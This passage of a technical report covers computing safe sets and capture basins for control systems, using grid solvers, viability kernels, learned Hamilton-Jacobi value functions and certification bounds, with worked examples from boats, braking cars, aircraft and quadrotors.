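4. Replace $V_i$ with $\min\{\,l_i,\; V_i + \Delta\tau\,\hat R_i\}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $V$ stops changing.

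Numerical analysts call the one-sided slopes *upwind differences* and the correction *Lax-Friedrichs dissipation*. Here $\alpha$ is the highest speed at which the state can move along the axis. With several state variables, each has its own pair of slopes and correction. The time step must satisfy the *CFL condition*, $\alpha\,\Delta\tau \le \Delta x$, so that the state cannot cross more than one cell per step.

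The drifting boat from the previous section, with $l = 0.5 + |x|$ and a current of up to 1 m/s either way, shows why the correction is needed. Here $R(p) = -|p|$ and $\alpha = 1$. The grid points are one metre apart and the time step is half a second. At $x = 0$ the two slopes are −1 and 1. A solver that used only one of them would get a rate of −1 and lower $V$ from 0.5 to 0, which would wrongly place the boat in the basin even though it can never run aground. With the correction, the rate is $0 + 1$, and taking the minimum with $l$ keeps $V$ at the correct value of 0.5.

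The correction also causes errors. After the first step, $V$ has the correct values of 0.5 at $x = 0$, 1.0 at $x = 1$ and 2.0 at $x = 2$. In the second step, the slopes on either side of $x = 1$ are 0.5 and 1, so $V$ changes there at a rate of $-0.75 + 0.25 = -0.5$ and falls to 0.75. This is too high, because the true value after one second is 0.5. A step that breaks the CFL condition causes a larger error. In two seconds the current can carry the boat across two cells, but the update uses only the nearest neighbours, and a single two-second step gives $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ at $x = 1$.

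Dissipation acts like diffusion, raising $V$ in valleys and lowering it on ridges, which rounds off the sharp corners of the basin. The manual of a widely used Matlab toolbox, *toolboxLS 1.1*, warns that in the worst case this makes the computed unsafe set too small, so that some unsafe states are treated as safe. It still advises choosing $\alpha$ too large rather than too small, because too small a value can make the computation unstable. The manual also notes that a solver that fails to find the worst disturbance overestimates the Hamiltonian and so underestimates the unsafe set.

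More elaborate slope estimates use more neighbours. In tests reported in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods version 1.0*, a third-order scheme took about 12 times as long as the simple differences above, and a fifth-order scheme took about 20 times as long. On a test function with jumps in its slope, the fifth-order scheme did not reach fifth-order accuracy and was less accurate than the third-order scheme at the jumps.

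### Two aircraft on a collision course

The standard test problem is the pursuit game between two aircraft. Each aircraft has a position and a heading, six numbers in all, but a collision depends only on where one is relative to the other. Three state variables are therefore enough: the pursuer's position $(x_1, x_2)$ and heading $x_3$ as seen from the evader. The evader turns at a rate $a$ and the pursuer at a rate $d$, each between −1 and 1. With both speeds set to 5, the dynamics are

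$$\dot x_1 = -5 + 5\cos x_3 + a x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = 5 \sin x_3 - a x_1, \qquad \dot x_3 = d - a$$

The aircraft collide when they come within a distance of 5, so the margin is $l = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - 5$. The Hamiltonian has a closed form:

$$R(p) = -5p_1 + 5p_1\cos x_3 + 5p_2 \sin x_3 + |p_1x_2 - p_2x_1 - p_3| - |p_3|$$

The first absolute value is the evader's contribution and the second is the pursuer's. Each does best by turning as hard as it can, so the solver only has to find the direction of each turn. With these numbers, *toolboxLS 1.1* gives the set at $\tau = 2.8$ as the final one.

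Mitchell and colleagues solved the game with 126 grid points along each axis, about two million in all. For identical aircraft, game theory gives exact points on the edge of the basin, and they compared their result with about 240,000 of these. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 per cent of a cell. They state that the error can have either sign, because they designed the scheme for accuracy rather than to guarantee an over-approximation. The error can be measured this way only for systems with an exact solution.

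They also computed basins with realistic aircraft parameters and checked them against about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

The grid can also reveal parts of the basin's edge that are hard to find by other means. In one pursuit game in the toolbox manual, the unsafe set develops a hole, a pocket of safe states surrounded by unsafe ones. The hole does not touch the failure set, so following trajectories backward from the failure set would easily miss it.

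### Deleting points with no safe successor

Viability theory has its own grid method, which computes the safe set directly. Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Approximation of the viability kernel*, published the algorithm that now carries his name. Let $K$ be the set of states that are not failures, and let $F(x)$ be the set of states that the agent can reach from $x$ in one step. The algorithm starts with $K^0 = K$ and repeats

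$$K^{n+1} = \{x \in K^n : F(x) \cap K^n \neq \emptyset\}$$

This is the trimming procedure from the five-state graph, applied to states instead of pairs.

A successor almost never lands exactly on a grid point, so the algorithm enlarges the dynamics by treating any grid point within a radius $r$ of a true successor as a successor too. The radius must be large enough that every state has a grid point within $r$. A bounded region has finitely many grid points, so the deletions stop after finitely many rounds. If a variable has no upper bound, such as economic output, Kittel and colleagues replace $x$ with $x/(x_{\text{mid}} + x)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the best resolution around $x_{\text{mid}}$.

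The enlargement can produce large optimistic errors. Suppose a boat with a dead engine drifts 0.4 metres per step towards a weir. It will go over from any starting point, so the viability kernel is empty. The grid points are one metre apart, and $r = 0.5$. A boat at the grid point 3 metres from the weir drifts to 2.6 metres, which is still within 0.5 metres of that point. The algorithm therefore accepts the point as its own successor and never deletes it. The same happens at every other point, so the computed kernel contains the whole river.

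Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, describe the result of such algorithms in two ways that seem to conflict. They call it an outer approximation of the viability kernel, which may contain doomed states, and also an inner approximation of the kernel of the enlarged dynamics. The weir example satisfies both descriptions. Under the enlarged dynamics the boat may shift by up to half a metre after every step, which is enough to cancel the drift, so every point on the river really is safe. In symbols,

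$$\text{computed kernel} \;\subseteq\; \text{kernel of the enlarged dynamics} \;\supseteq\; \text{true kernel}$$

These inclusions alone still allow conservative errors, where the computed kernel misses some safe points. A larger radius prevents them. Let $L$ be a number such that two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart after one step with the same action. If a grid point lies within $r$ of a safe state, and an action takes that state to a safe successor $y$, the same action takes the grid point to within $Lr$ of $y$. Some grid point lies within $r$ of $y$, so a radius of $(1+L)r$ is enough to accept the original grid point. If $K$ is widened by $r$ as well, the algorithm never deletes a grid point within $r$ of a safe state, and all its errors are optimistic.

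"Outer approximation" is therefore a warning when it refers to the safe set, but a reassurance when it refers to the basin.

*An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1995) proves that kernels computed on suitable finite sets converge to the true kernel. *Some Algorithms for Differential Games with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) proves convergence for games with an opponent. Neither theorem bounds the error on a particular grid. At the weir, a spacing of 0.5 metres with $r = 0.25$ is fine enough. From 3 metres the boat drifts to 2.6, the only point in range is 2.5, and the algorithm goes on to delete every point. At a spacing of one metre, it wrongly deletes none. The spacing also has to shrink faster than the time step. If the time step is ten times shorter, the error returns even with points 10 centimetres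 apart, because the boat drifts only 4 centimetres per step and $r$ is 5 centimetres.

Liniger and Lygeros obtain a guarantee at a fixed grid spacing by treating the grid error as an adversarial disturbance of size up to $Lr$ at every step. They keep only the grid points from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. Any state in the cell around such a point then has an action that leads to a cell in the computed set. The remaining errors are conservative, meaning that the set may exclude some safe states. The method lets the agent see the disturbance before it acts, which would be unrealistic for wind but is justified here because the disturbance represents the state's position within its cell, and the controller measures the state. The method requires a known $L$, a square grid and a finite list of actions.

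They tested both versions on miniature race cars, using a planning model with four state variables: two for position, one for heading, and one for which of 129 constant-velocity motions the car was making. On a track 37 centimetres wide, the finer grid had 157 million points, spaced 3 centimetres apart. The ordinary algorithm took 12 hours and the cautious one took 110. The ordinary kernel contained about 35 per cent of the grid points at every spacing they tried. The cautious kernel was much smaller on coarse grids and approached the ordinary one as the grid became finer.

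In simulation, the car left the track limits in 3 of 10,000 time steps with the ordinary kernel and in 6 with the cautious one. The guarantee holds for the planning model, in which the car changes velocity instantly, but the simulated car could not do that.

A viability algorithm only classifies each grid point as inside or outside the basin, so it cannot locate the boundary more precisely than one cell. A level-set method interpolates between values of $V$, which is how the aircraft computation reached an average error of 3 per cent of a cell. However, viability methods can handle some discontinuous dynamics, and Mitchell and colleagues note that some of them guaranteed the direction of their error when no Hamilton-Jacobi scheme did.

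### How the cost grows

Both methods store at least one number per grid point, and the number of points is exponential in the number of state variables. With 101 points along each axis and 4 bytes per value, storing $V$ once takes:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 41 kB |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4 MB |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 MB |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 42 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 TB |

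A full model of a quadrotor usually has twelve state variables, and storing its grid would take $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ bytes. Halving the grid spacing with three variables gives eight times as many points, and the CFL condition also halves the time step, so the computation increases sixteenfold. With six variables, it increases by a factor of 128.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that up to three variables could be handled interactively and that four or five were "slow but feasible". A coarser grid allows more variables. With 21 points per axis, six variables need only 343 MB, but in a room 10 metres wide the points are half a metre apart.

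### Splitting the system

If a system's parts barely interact, an engineer can compute a basin for each part on a smaller grid. Li (2020) notes in *Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that an exact split requires self-contained subsystems, which many systems lack. An older alternative projects the basin onto fewer variables. Any error from the projection makes the basin larger, and Li finds that the result can be too conservative.

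Li's own method covers systems in which the variables form a chain, and treats any variable missing from a subsystem as a disturbance. In one example, the chain is position, velocity, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration. The solver for position and velocity has no value for acceleration, so at each velocity it uses the worst acceleration found at that velocity in the other subsystem's tube. The combined result contains the true tube, so it is conservative apart from numerical error. Li used the method to compute a two-second tube for a six-variable car model that had been considered intractable.

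Splitting the failure set instead of the system can produce optimistic errors, because the basin for the whole set can be larger than the basins for its parts combined. Suppose a car can avoid the obstacle on its left only by steering right, and the one on its right only by steering left. The car is outside the basin of each obstacle taken alone, but it will hit one of them.

### Starting from an earlier solution

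When the dynamics or the failure set changes slightly, a solver can start from the old value function instead of from $l$. Whether this *warm start* gives the correct basin depends on the function it starts from.

Suppose the braking car's brakes weaken from 5 to 4 m/s². The old solution is $V = x - v^2/10$. Under the new dynamics its Hamiltonian is $-v + 4v/5 = -v/5$, which is negative, so the solver lowers $V$ until it reaches the correct $x - v^2/8$. If the brakes are then repaired, the solver starts from $x - v^2/8$, and the Hamiltonian is $-v + 5v/4 = v/4$, which is positive. Many solvers can never raise $V$ because they cap this rate at zero instead of taking the minimum with $l$. At 20 m/s they would leave the edge of the basin at 50 metres, although 40 is now correct. Taking the minimum with $l$ lets $V$ recover in this case, but if the solver starts from a wrong solution of the stationary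 equation, such as $x - v^2/10 - 10$, it changes nothing.

A starting function that is too high is safe as long as it is nowhere above $l$. The solver then lowers it to the correct answer. If it is somewhere above $l$ and the solver only caps the rate, the computation can leave out part of the failure set.

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) recompute only part of the grid in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Their HJ-PATCH algorithm starts from an approximate value function, for example one learned by a neural network, and updates only the points near the edge of the safe set, where $V$ is close to zero. After each round it keeps the points whose value fell, adds their neighbours, and drops any no longer near the edge. When no points remain, the edge is consistent with the dynamics on the grid. The paper proves that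 if the algorithm converges, it finds the largest safe set contained in the initial one, so safe states that the initial function wrongly excluded stay excluded.

They tested the results in a safety filter, which overrides any action that would lead into the basin, using controllers that would fail without it. On a two-variable cruise-control problem, 14 of 100 runs failed when the filter used the plain distance to the obstacle as its value function. None failed with the repaired function, which took about 2 per cent of the updates needed for a computation over the whole grid.

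With more variables, they had to use coarser grids, and the failures did not disappear. The shares of failed runs for two quadrotor models, each with a neural-network controller, were:

| Value function in the filter | Four variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, unrepaired | 66.1% | 2.3% |
| Recomputed on the whole grid | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| Repaired with HJ-PATCH | 4.4% | 0.5% |

HJ-PATCH needed about 14 times fewer updates than recomputing the whole grid with four variables, and 100 times fewer with six. In the six-variable model, recomputing the whole grid made the filter worse than the learned function it started from. With a different controller, the learned function failed in 57.3 per cent of runs, the whole-grid solution in 16.2 per cent and the function repaired by HJ-PATCH in 0.7 per cent. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the remaining failures come from the coarse grid.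 They suggest adding a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing to get a guarantee between the grid points, much as Liniger and Lygeros do.

Local repair also leaves $V$ inaccurate away from the basin's edge. In the four-variable model, $V$ was too flat inside the basin, so a quadrotor that had entered it returned more slowly.

### Hardware and software

Each grid point's update depends only on nearby values from the previous step, so a solver can update many points at once. This speeds up the computation without changing the result, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per axis, a hundredfold speedup allows about one more state variable in the same running time.

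Ian Mitchell's Matlab toolbox is the oldest and best documented of the common packages. In *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, Mitchell lists version 1.1.1 as working with Matlab releases from 2012 and says that other versions have not been tested directly. Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) describe three later packages. helperOC adds reachability functions to Mitchell's toolbox. BEACLS, written in C++ for graphics processors, runs the same methods up to 200 times faster. optimized_dp has a Python interface and runs over 100 times faster than helperOC even without a graphics processor. Tonkens and colleagues built HJ-PATCH on optimized_dp and on hj_reachability, which uses the JAX library. Kittel and colleagues published PyViability, a Python library for viability kernels.

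*LevelSetPy* (2025) is a more recent package for graphics processors. Its description still lists the computation needed to update the grid as exponential and notes that most existing solvers run on a single processor thread. To reach six variables in the results above, Li accepted a basin larger than the true one, and Tonkens and colleagues accepted a grid too coarse to guarantee safety.

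## Learning the value function with a neural network

A neural network can approximate the value function without a grid by taking a state as input and outputting an estimate of $V$. Its memory use depends on how many weights it has. A network with three layers of 512 units needs about 2 MB for the twelve state variables of a quadrotor, compared with $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ bytes for the grid in the previous section. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods at six state variables and lists learned methods with results on as many as 112.

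Engineers either train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states, or use reinforcement learning to train it on individual steps of the system. The network's errors are harder to control than those of a value function computed on a grid, because training corrects the network only at sampled states, and changing the weights to improve the output at one state also changes it at others.

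### Training on the equation itself

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network $V_\theta(s,t)$ on the equation and its end condition. The letter $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\big|V_\theta(s,T) - l(s)\big| \;+\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{s,t}\,\Big|\min\Big\{ l(s) - V_\theta,\;\; \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V_\theta \cdot f \Big\}\Big|$$

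The first term penalizes wrong values at the end time. The second penalizes the *residual*, the amount by which the left side of the equation differs from zero, and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each training step draws random states and times, computes the network's output and its derivatives, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Training requires a formula for the dynamics but no simulated runs or examples of correct values.

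The value at an early time depends on the values at later times, so DeepReach begins training near $T$ and gradually extends the range of times backward. Its network uses sine activations because the equation depends on the gradient of the network's output. The more common ReLU activations make that output piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps between pieces. Later variants write $V_\theta = l + (T-t)\,N_\theta$, where $N_\theta$ is the network, so that the end condition holds exactly and training only has to reduce the residual.

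A small average residual does not guarantee a small error at every state. For the drifting boat, the wrong solution $W = 0.5 + |x| - H$ has the correct values at the end time and satisfies the equation everywhere except at $x = 0$. Random samples almost never land on that point, so $W$ would have a loss of zero. A smooth network cannot reproduce the kink, but it could round it off over a width of one centimetre. The residual there is at most 1, so its average over a channel 20 metres long is at most 0.0005. With five seconds to go, such a network would output about −4.5 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 0.5, and would wrongly place the boat in the capture basin.

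That error is conservative, but optimistic errors can occur when the samples miss a small dangerous region. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each of six variables takes up one millionth of the state space. A million random samples will include about one state from it, and a residual of 10 throughout the region adds 0.00001 to the average residual.

A bound at every state would be much more useful. If the residual and end-time error of a smooth $V_\theta$ were both below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, $V_\theta$ would be within $\varepsilon(1+H)$ of the true value. Sampling alone cannot establish such a bound. The next section covers methods that check a learned basin.

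### The safety Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning needs only recorded steps from a simulator or a real system, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Without a discount, the equation for each step would be the one we used on the five-state graph, $V(s) = \min\{l(s), \max_a V(s')\}$.

The calculation on the graph started from $V = l$, but a network starts from random weights. This matters because the undiscounted equation has many solutions. State A has a margin of 3 and can move only to itself, so its equation is $V(A) = \min\{3, V(A)\}$, and any number up to 3 satisfies it. If the network initially outputs −5 at A, the equation gives −5 as the training target, so training never corrects the error.

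Jaime Fisac and four co-authors added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 in 2019:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{ l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \big\}$$

The only solution at A is now 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an output of −5 leads to a target of −4.92, and each further round removes 1 per cent of the remaining error.

The same happens at every state. Taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. An update with this property is a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to a single solution from any starting point. This holds when each round computes the update exactly at every state. A learner instead draws a batch of recorded steps, computes the right side of the equation with its current network, and adjusts the weights to bring the left side closer.

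### How the discount shortens the horizon

The discount makes convergence possible but introduces an optimistic error. The current margin $l(s)$ is never smaller than $\min\{l(s), \max_a V(s')\}$, so mixing the two can only raise the value.

We can calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose the margin is +1 until failure and −1 afterwards, and let $V_n$ be the value of a doomed state that is $n$ steps from failure when the agent does its best. At the failure itself, $V_0 = -1$. Each step further back gives $V_n = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{n-1}$, and therefore

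$$V_n = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

The value $1 - 2\gamma^n$ is positive when $\gamma^n$ is below one half, which happens once $n$ exceeds about 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 693 for $\gamma = 0.999$. At 50 steps per second, these limits are 1.4 and 13.9 seconds. States beyond them are still in the capture basin, but the sign of $V$ classifies them as safe. Training for longer or using a larger network doesn't help, because $1 - 2\gamma^n$ is the exact solution of the discounted equation.

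The discount acts like a $1-\gamma$ chance at each step that the run ends early. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run lasts 100 steps on average, and a failure much later than that has little effect on the value. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the set they compute with the discounted equation as finite-horizon.

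Unlike the exact basin, the error also depends on the scale of the margin. If the margin at failure is −9 instead of −1, the value becomes $1 - 10\gamma^n$, which is negative for $n$ up to 229 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A margin that falls gradually before failure also reduces the error but does not remove it. The braking car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose the margin is the car's distance to the wall, negative past the wall, and there are ten time steps per second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount raises the value at that speed by about 5 metres, so the estimated basin extends only 35 metres from the wall. A car 37 metres away is therefore classified as safe, although it will hit the wall at about 5.5 m/s. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the estimated basin extends about 39.5 metres.

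The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. The solution then approaches the undiscounted value function, but convergence slows. Reducing an error to a tenth takes about 230 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 2,300 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Training with a low $\gamma$ first gives the later rounds a better starting point. With margins of +1 and −1, a maximum delay $H^*$ of 1,000 steps requires a final $\gamma$ above 0.9993. A designer who does not know $H^*$ cannot tell whether the final $\gamma$ is high enough.

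### A discount that preserves the sign

An alternative is to multiply the future margin by the discount instead of averaging it with the present one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* does this by scoring a run by its smallest discounted margin, $\gamma^t l(s_t)$. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. If the agent checks the margin once per step, the equation for avoiding failure is

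$$V(s) = \min\big\{ l(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s') \big\}$$

In the example with margins of +1 and −1, a state $n$ steps from failure now has the value $-\gamma^n$, which is negative for every $n$. If the agent can avoid failure forever, the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so the value is 0. Here a value of zero means the state is safe, unlike in the rest of this report.

The 2026 paper proves that this update is a contraction in continuous time, and that its unique solution matches that of the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation. As the steps used to simulate the motion shrink, a discrete-time version converges to the same solution. The paper proves these results for reaching a target and states that the proofs also apply to avoiding failure. The proofs don't cover disturbances or the error from fitting a network. The combined step of updating and fitting may not be a contraction, and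 the paper does not establish whether it converges.

*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had already proved that a sign-preserving update converges for discrete-time systems with a disturbance. The newer paper adds the exact link to the continuous-time equation.

Preserving the sign makes distant failures hard to detect numerically. The table gives the exact values for margins of +1 and −1:

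| Steps to failure | Averaging, γ = 0.99 | Averaging, γ = 0.999 | Sign-preserving, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| 50 | −0.21 | −0.90 | −0.61 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.81 | −0.37 |
| 500 | 0.99 | −0.21 | −0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.00004 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a doomed state 500 steps from failure, a network has to distinguish −0.007 from 0. If its error can be 0.01 in either direction, it can't reliably separate safe states from doomed ones more than about 460 steps from failure. Li and colleagues saw signs of this problem even with a grid. In theory their method gives the same set for every discount factor, but the sets they computed differed somewhat. They attribute this to powers of a small $\gamma$ being hard to tell from zero.

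The infinite-horizon value is also 0 throughout the safe set, both just outside the basin and far from it, so a controller can no longer use the gradient to steer away from the basin's edge.

### Training against an adversary

To include a disturbance, the learner replaces $\max_a V(s')$ with $\max_a \min_d V(s')$. Li and colleagues allowed two actions and two disturbances, so their program could compare all four pairs at every state. With continuous actions and disturbances, there are too many pairs to compare.

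ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023, trains a second policy, the adversary, to choose the disturbance. In each simulated step, the control policy picks an action and the adversary picks a disturbance within the stated bounds. A value network, the *critic*, learns from the result. The control policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates higher, and the adversary shifts towards disturbances that it rates lower. As training continues and the adversary improves, the control policy faces stronger disturbances.

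The adversary is not guaranteed to find the worst disturbance. If it doesn't, the critic's estimate of the value is too optimistic. Li and colleagues found a few states where their learned control and disturbance policies did not fit together, and they suggest that training had settled in a local optimum.

Results for methods with an adversary also come from smaller systems. In the table by Ganai and colleagues, no method that handles an adversarial disturbance has results on a system with more than ten state variables, and ISAACS has results on a system with five. The method with results on 112 variables assumes deterministic dynamics with no disturbance, so its success doesn't show that worst-case basins can be learned at that size.

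### Sources of error and their directions

| Source | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging discount | Optimistic | It gives late failures too little weight |
| Imperfect avoiding policy | Conservative | The value describes a policy that fails from more states than the best one |
| Weak adversary | Optimistic | The value leaves out the worst disturbance |
| Maximum over noisy estimates | Optimistic | It favours actions whose value the network overestimates |
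| Unsampled states | Either | No training target corrects the network there |

If the learner uses an imperfect policy's action in place of the best one, the critic learns that policy's failure region, which is a conservative error. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) reduces this error by comparing the policy's action with random variations of it at each state. For a fixed critic, the best of these candidates can never score higher than the best of all actions, so leaving actions out is conservative.

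But choosing the highest of several noisy estimates causes an error in the other direction. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of −0.1, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 0.05 on average, so a doomed state looks safe. The next update passes this error on to earlier states. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate.

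Li and colleagues instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the value at each update. With exact updates, the result is between $\lambda$ and $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ below the true value. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the gap is between 0.05 and 5, so the method may exclude much of the safe set in order to guarantee against optimistic errors. They tested the penalty on a task in which one cart had to reach a target without coming too close to two others. From 1,000 starts in each learned set, the success rate rose from 85.4 per cent without the penalty to 91.3 per cent with $\lambda = 0.05$. The learned set shrank to 82.5 per cent of its original size. The networks also trained for different lengths of time, which may explain part of the improvement.

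The penalty does not work for the infinite-horizon problem in which the only goal is to avoid failure. All safe states then have the value 0 under the sign-preserving equation, so any penalty would make their values negative and put them in the estimated basin. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero for that problem.

States missing from the data are a particular problem for offline learning, where the learner cannot try new actions. Jiang and colleagues learn their safety value from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres. The recordings can include skids that ordinary driving data would lack, but the network has no training targets to correct it in situations they leave out. Online learning has a related problem, because a policy visits fewer states near the edge of the basin as it gets better at avoiding danger.

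If the critic's error were at most $\varepsilon$ at every relevant state and action, a designer could rule out optimistic errors by requiring an estimated margin of at least $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. *Safe Score Matching* proves this but assumes the bound. Its experiments keep the threshold at zero, and the authors say it is generally hard to know when such a bound holds.

### Accuracy on known dynamics

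In small systems, researchers can compare a learned basin with one computed by other means. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* does so for a car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle, a problem with three state variables. The paper reports that the edge of the learned basin aligns well with a grid solution from helperOC, but it shows this only in plots and gives no error rate. For a simpler two-variable system, training used 200,000 batches of 16,384 states, or about 3.3 billion samples. A grid with 101 points per axis has about 10,000 points, so in small systems a network can take far more computation than a grid.

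*VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) measured errors on pendulums with one, two and three joints (two, four and six state variables). The pendulum had to stay within limits on its joint angles and speeds. For a given position and direction of motion, it can still stop in time only up to some maximum speed. The method finds this speed by solving an optimization problem. Each solution gives a state on the edge of the safe set, and the method trains a network on many such states.

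They compared it with two other methods. One repeatedly updates a value function and fits a new network after each round. The other trains a classifier on safe and unsafe states and chooses new samples near its current boundary. The table gives the root mean square error in the highest safe speed, in radians per second, for joints limited to 10 radians per second:

| State variables | Repeated value updates | Classifier | Edge states (VBOC) |
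|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

La Rocca and colleagues attribute the poor result of the repeated updates to errors that accumulate because each network learns from the previous one. The number of samples also matters. To finish within six hours on six variables, they had to limit this method to 12 points per axis. The test states came from the same optimization method that generated VBOC's training data, and VBOC relies on the fact that slowing a robot arm down never makes a safe state unsafe. The results therefore don't show that VBOC would be as accurate on other systems. Squared error also doesn't distinguish between predicting too high a speed, which is optimistic, and predicting too low a speed, which is conservative.

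In larger systems, researchers usually simulate runs from states that the network classifies as safe. Li and colleagues did this for the three carts, which have six state variables, this time requiring only that the first cart keep a safe distance from the others. They drew 1,000 starts from the learned safe set and simulated each for 600 steps, or 12 seconds. The cart kept its distance in 79.2 per cent of the runs.

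The failure rate can differ from the share of optimistic errors. Some failed runs may have started from safe states where the learned policy chose badly, and some successful runs may have started in the basin, if the learned disturbance was too weak or failure would have come after the 600th step. No true basin was available for comparison. The test also drew every start from inside the learned safe set, so it could not reveal conservative errors.

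*Safe Score Matching* uses a similar test for quadrotors and for a fixed-wing aircraft with 16 state variables. Each method classifies a set of starting states, and each classification is checked by running the method's own policy from that state. The *false-safe rate* is the share of states classified as safe from which the policy fails. The rate measures how well the classifications match the policy's failure region, not the basin.

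The new method had the lowest false-safe rate on the aircraft and on a quadrotor with nine state variables. On a planar quadrotor that had to fly close to its altitude limits, RESPO, an earlier reachability-based method, had a lower rate than the new method and classified more states as safe. A method that constrains only the average cost had the highest false-safe rate on all three tasks.

With the nine-variable quadrotor, raising the number of candidate actions from 8 to 32 eliminated the safety violations seen in testing, but the quadrotor ended further from its target.

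Results can also vary widely between training runs of the same method. *Safe Score Matching* trained each method five times, from different random seeds, on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The paper's new method almost never exceeded the limit, but two of the five policies trained with RAC, another method based on reachability, exceeded it at almost every step.

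## Checking a learned basin by proof and by sampling

Two training runs of the same method can produce one reliable network and one that fails almost every time, so engineers have to check the specific network they plan to use. They can prove a bound on its error at every state, or simulate runs from random states and estimate how often it fails. The complete proofs described below cover only systems with two state variables. Sampling works for simulated systems of any size but gives a weaker guarantee.

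### From a residual to a bound on the error

To rule out optimistic errors, it is enough to bound the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in one direction. Suppose that the learned value function $V_\theta$ is smooth and never exceeds the safety margin $l$, and that at every state and time

$$\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_d \nabla V_\theta \cdot f(s,a,d) \ge -\delta$$

The left side is the rate at which $V_\theta$ changes during a run if the agent takes the action the network rates best and the disturbance takes its worst value. So $V_\theta$ falls by at most $\delta$ per second. If it starts above $\delta H$, it is still positive after $H$ seconds, and because $l$ is at least as large, the system has not failed. Raising the threshold for "safe" from 0 to $\delta H$ therefore removes every optimistic error over that horizon. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026)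 prove this result in *ConDR*. They also build the condition $V_\theta \le l$ into the network, which outputs $l$ minus a nonnegative quantity.

Suppose a network has learned $x - v^2/12$ for the braking car, whose true value is $x - v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, the learned edge of the basin is 33.3 metres from the wall instead of 40, so a car at 35 metres is classified as safe although it cannot avoid the wall. Under full braking, the network's value changes at the rate $-v + 5v/6 = -v/6$, so the largest residual for speeds up to 20 m/s is $\delta = 3.33$. Over four seconds, the threshold rises by 13.3 metres, which moves the corrected edge to 46.7 metres. The correction overshoots by 6.7 metres because it applies the largest residual for all four seconds, although the residual shrinks as the car slows down. With a horizon of eight seconds, the edge would move to 60 metres, even though the true basin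 stops growing after four.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove the two-sided bound mentioned in the previous section. If the network is within $\varepsilon_1$ of $l$ at the end time and its residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere, then

$$|V_\theta(s,t) - V(s,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

For the smoothed network of the drifting boat, the largest residual was 1, so the bound with five seconds left is 5. The network's actual error at $x = 0$ was also 5, on the conservative side. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) finds that, in the systems it studies, a network that fits the equation everywhere except at kinks errs on the optimistic side instead. For ordinary optimal control, where costs add up over time, *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed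 Neural Network Solutions* (2026) derives similar bounds by comparing the residual with the running cost.

### Proving that no larger residual exists

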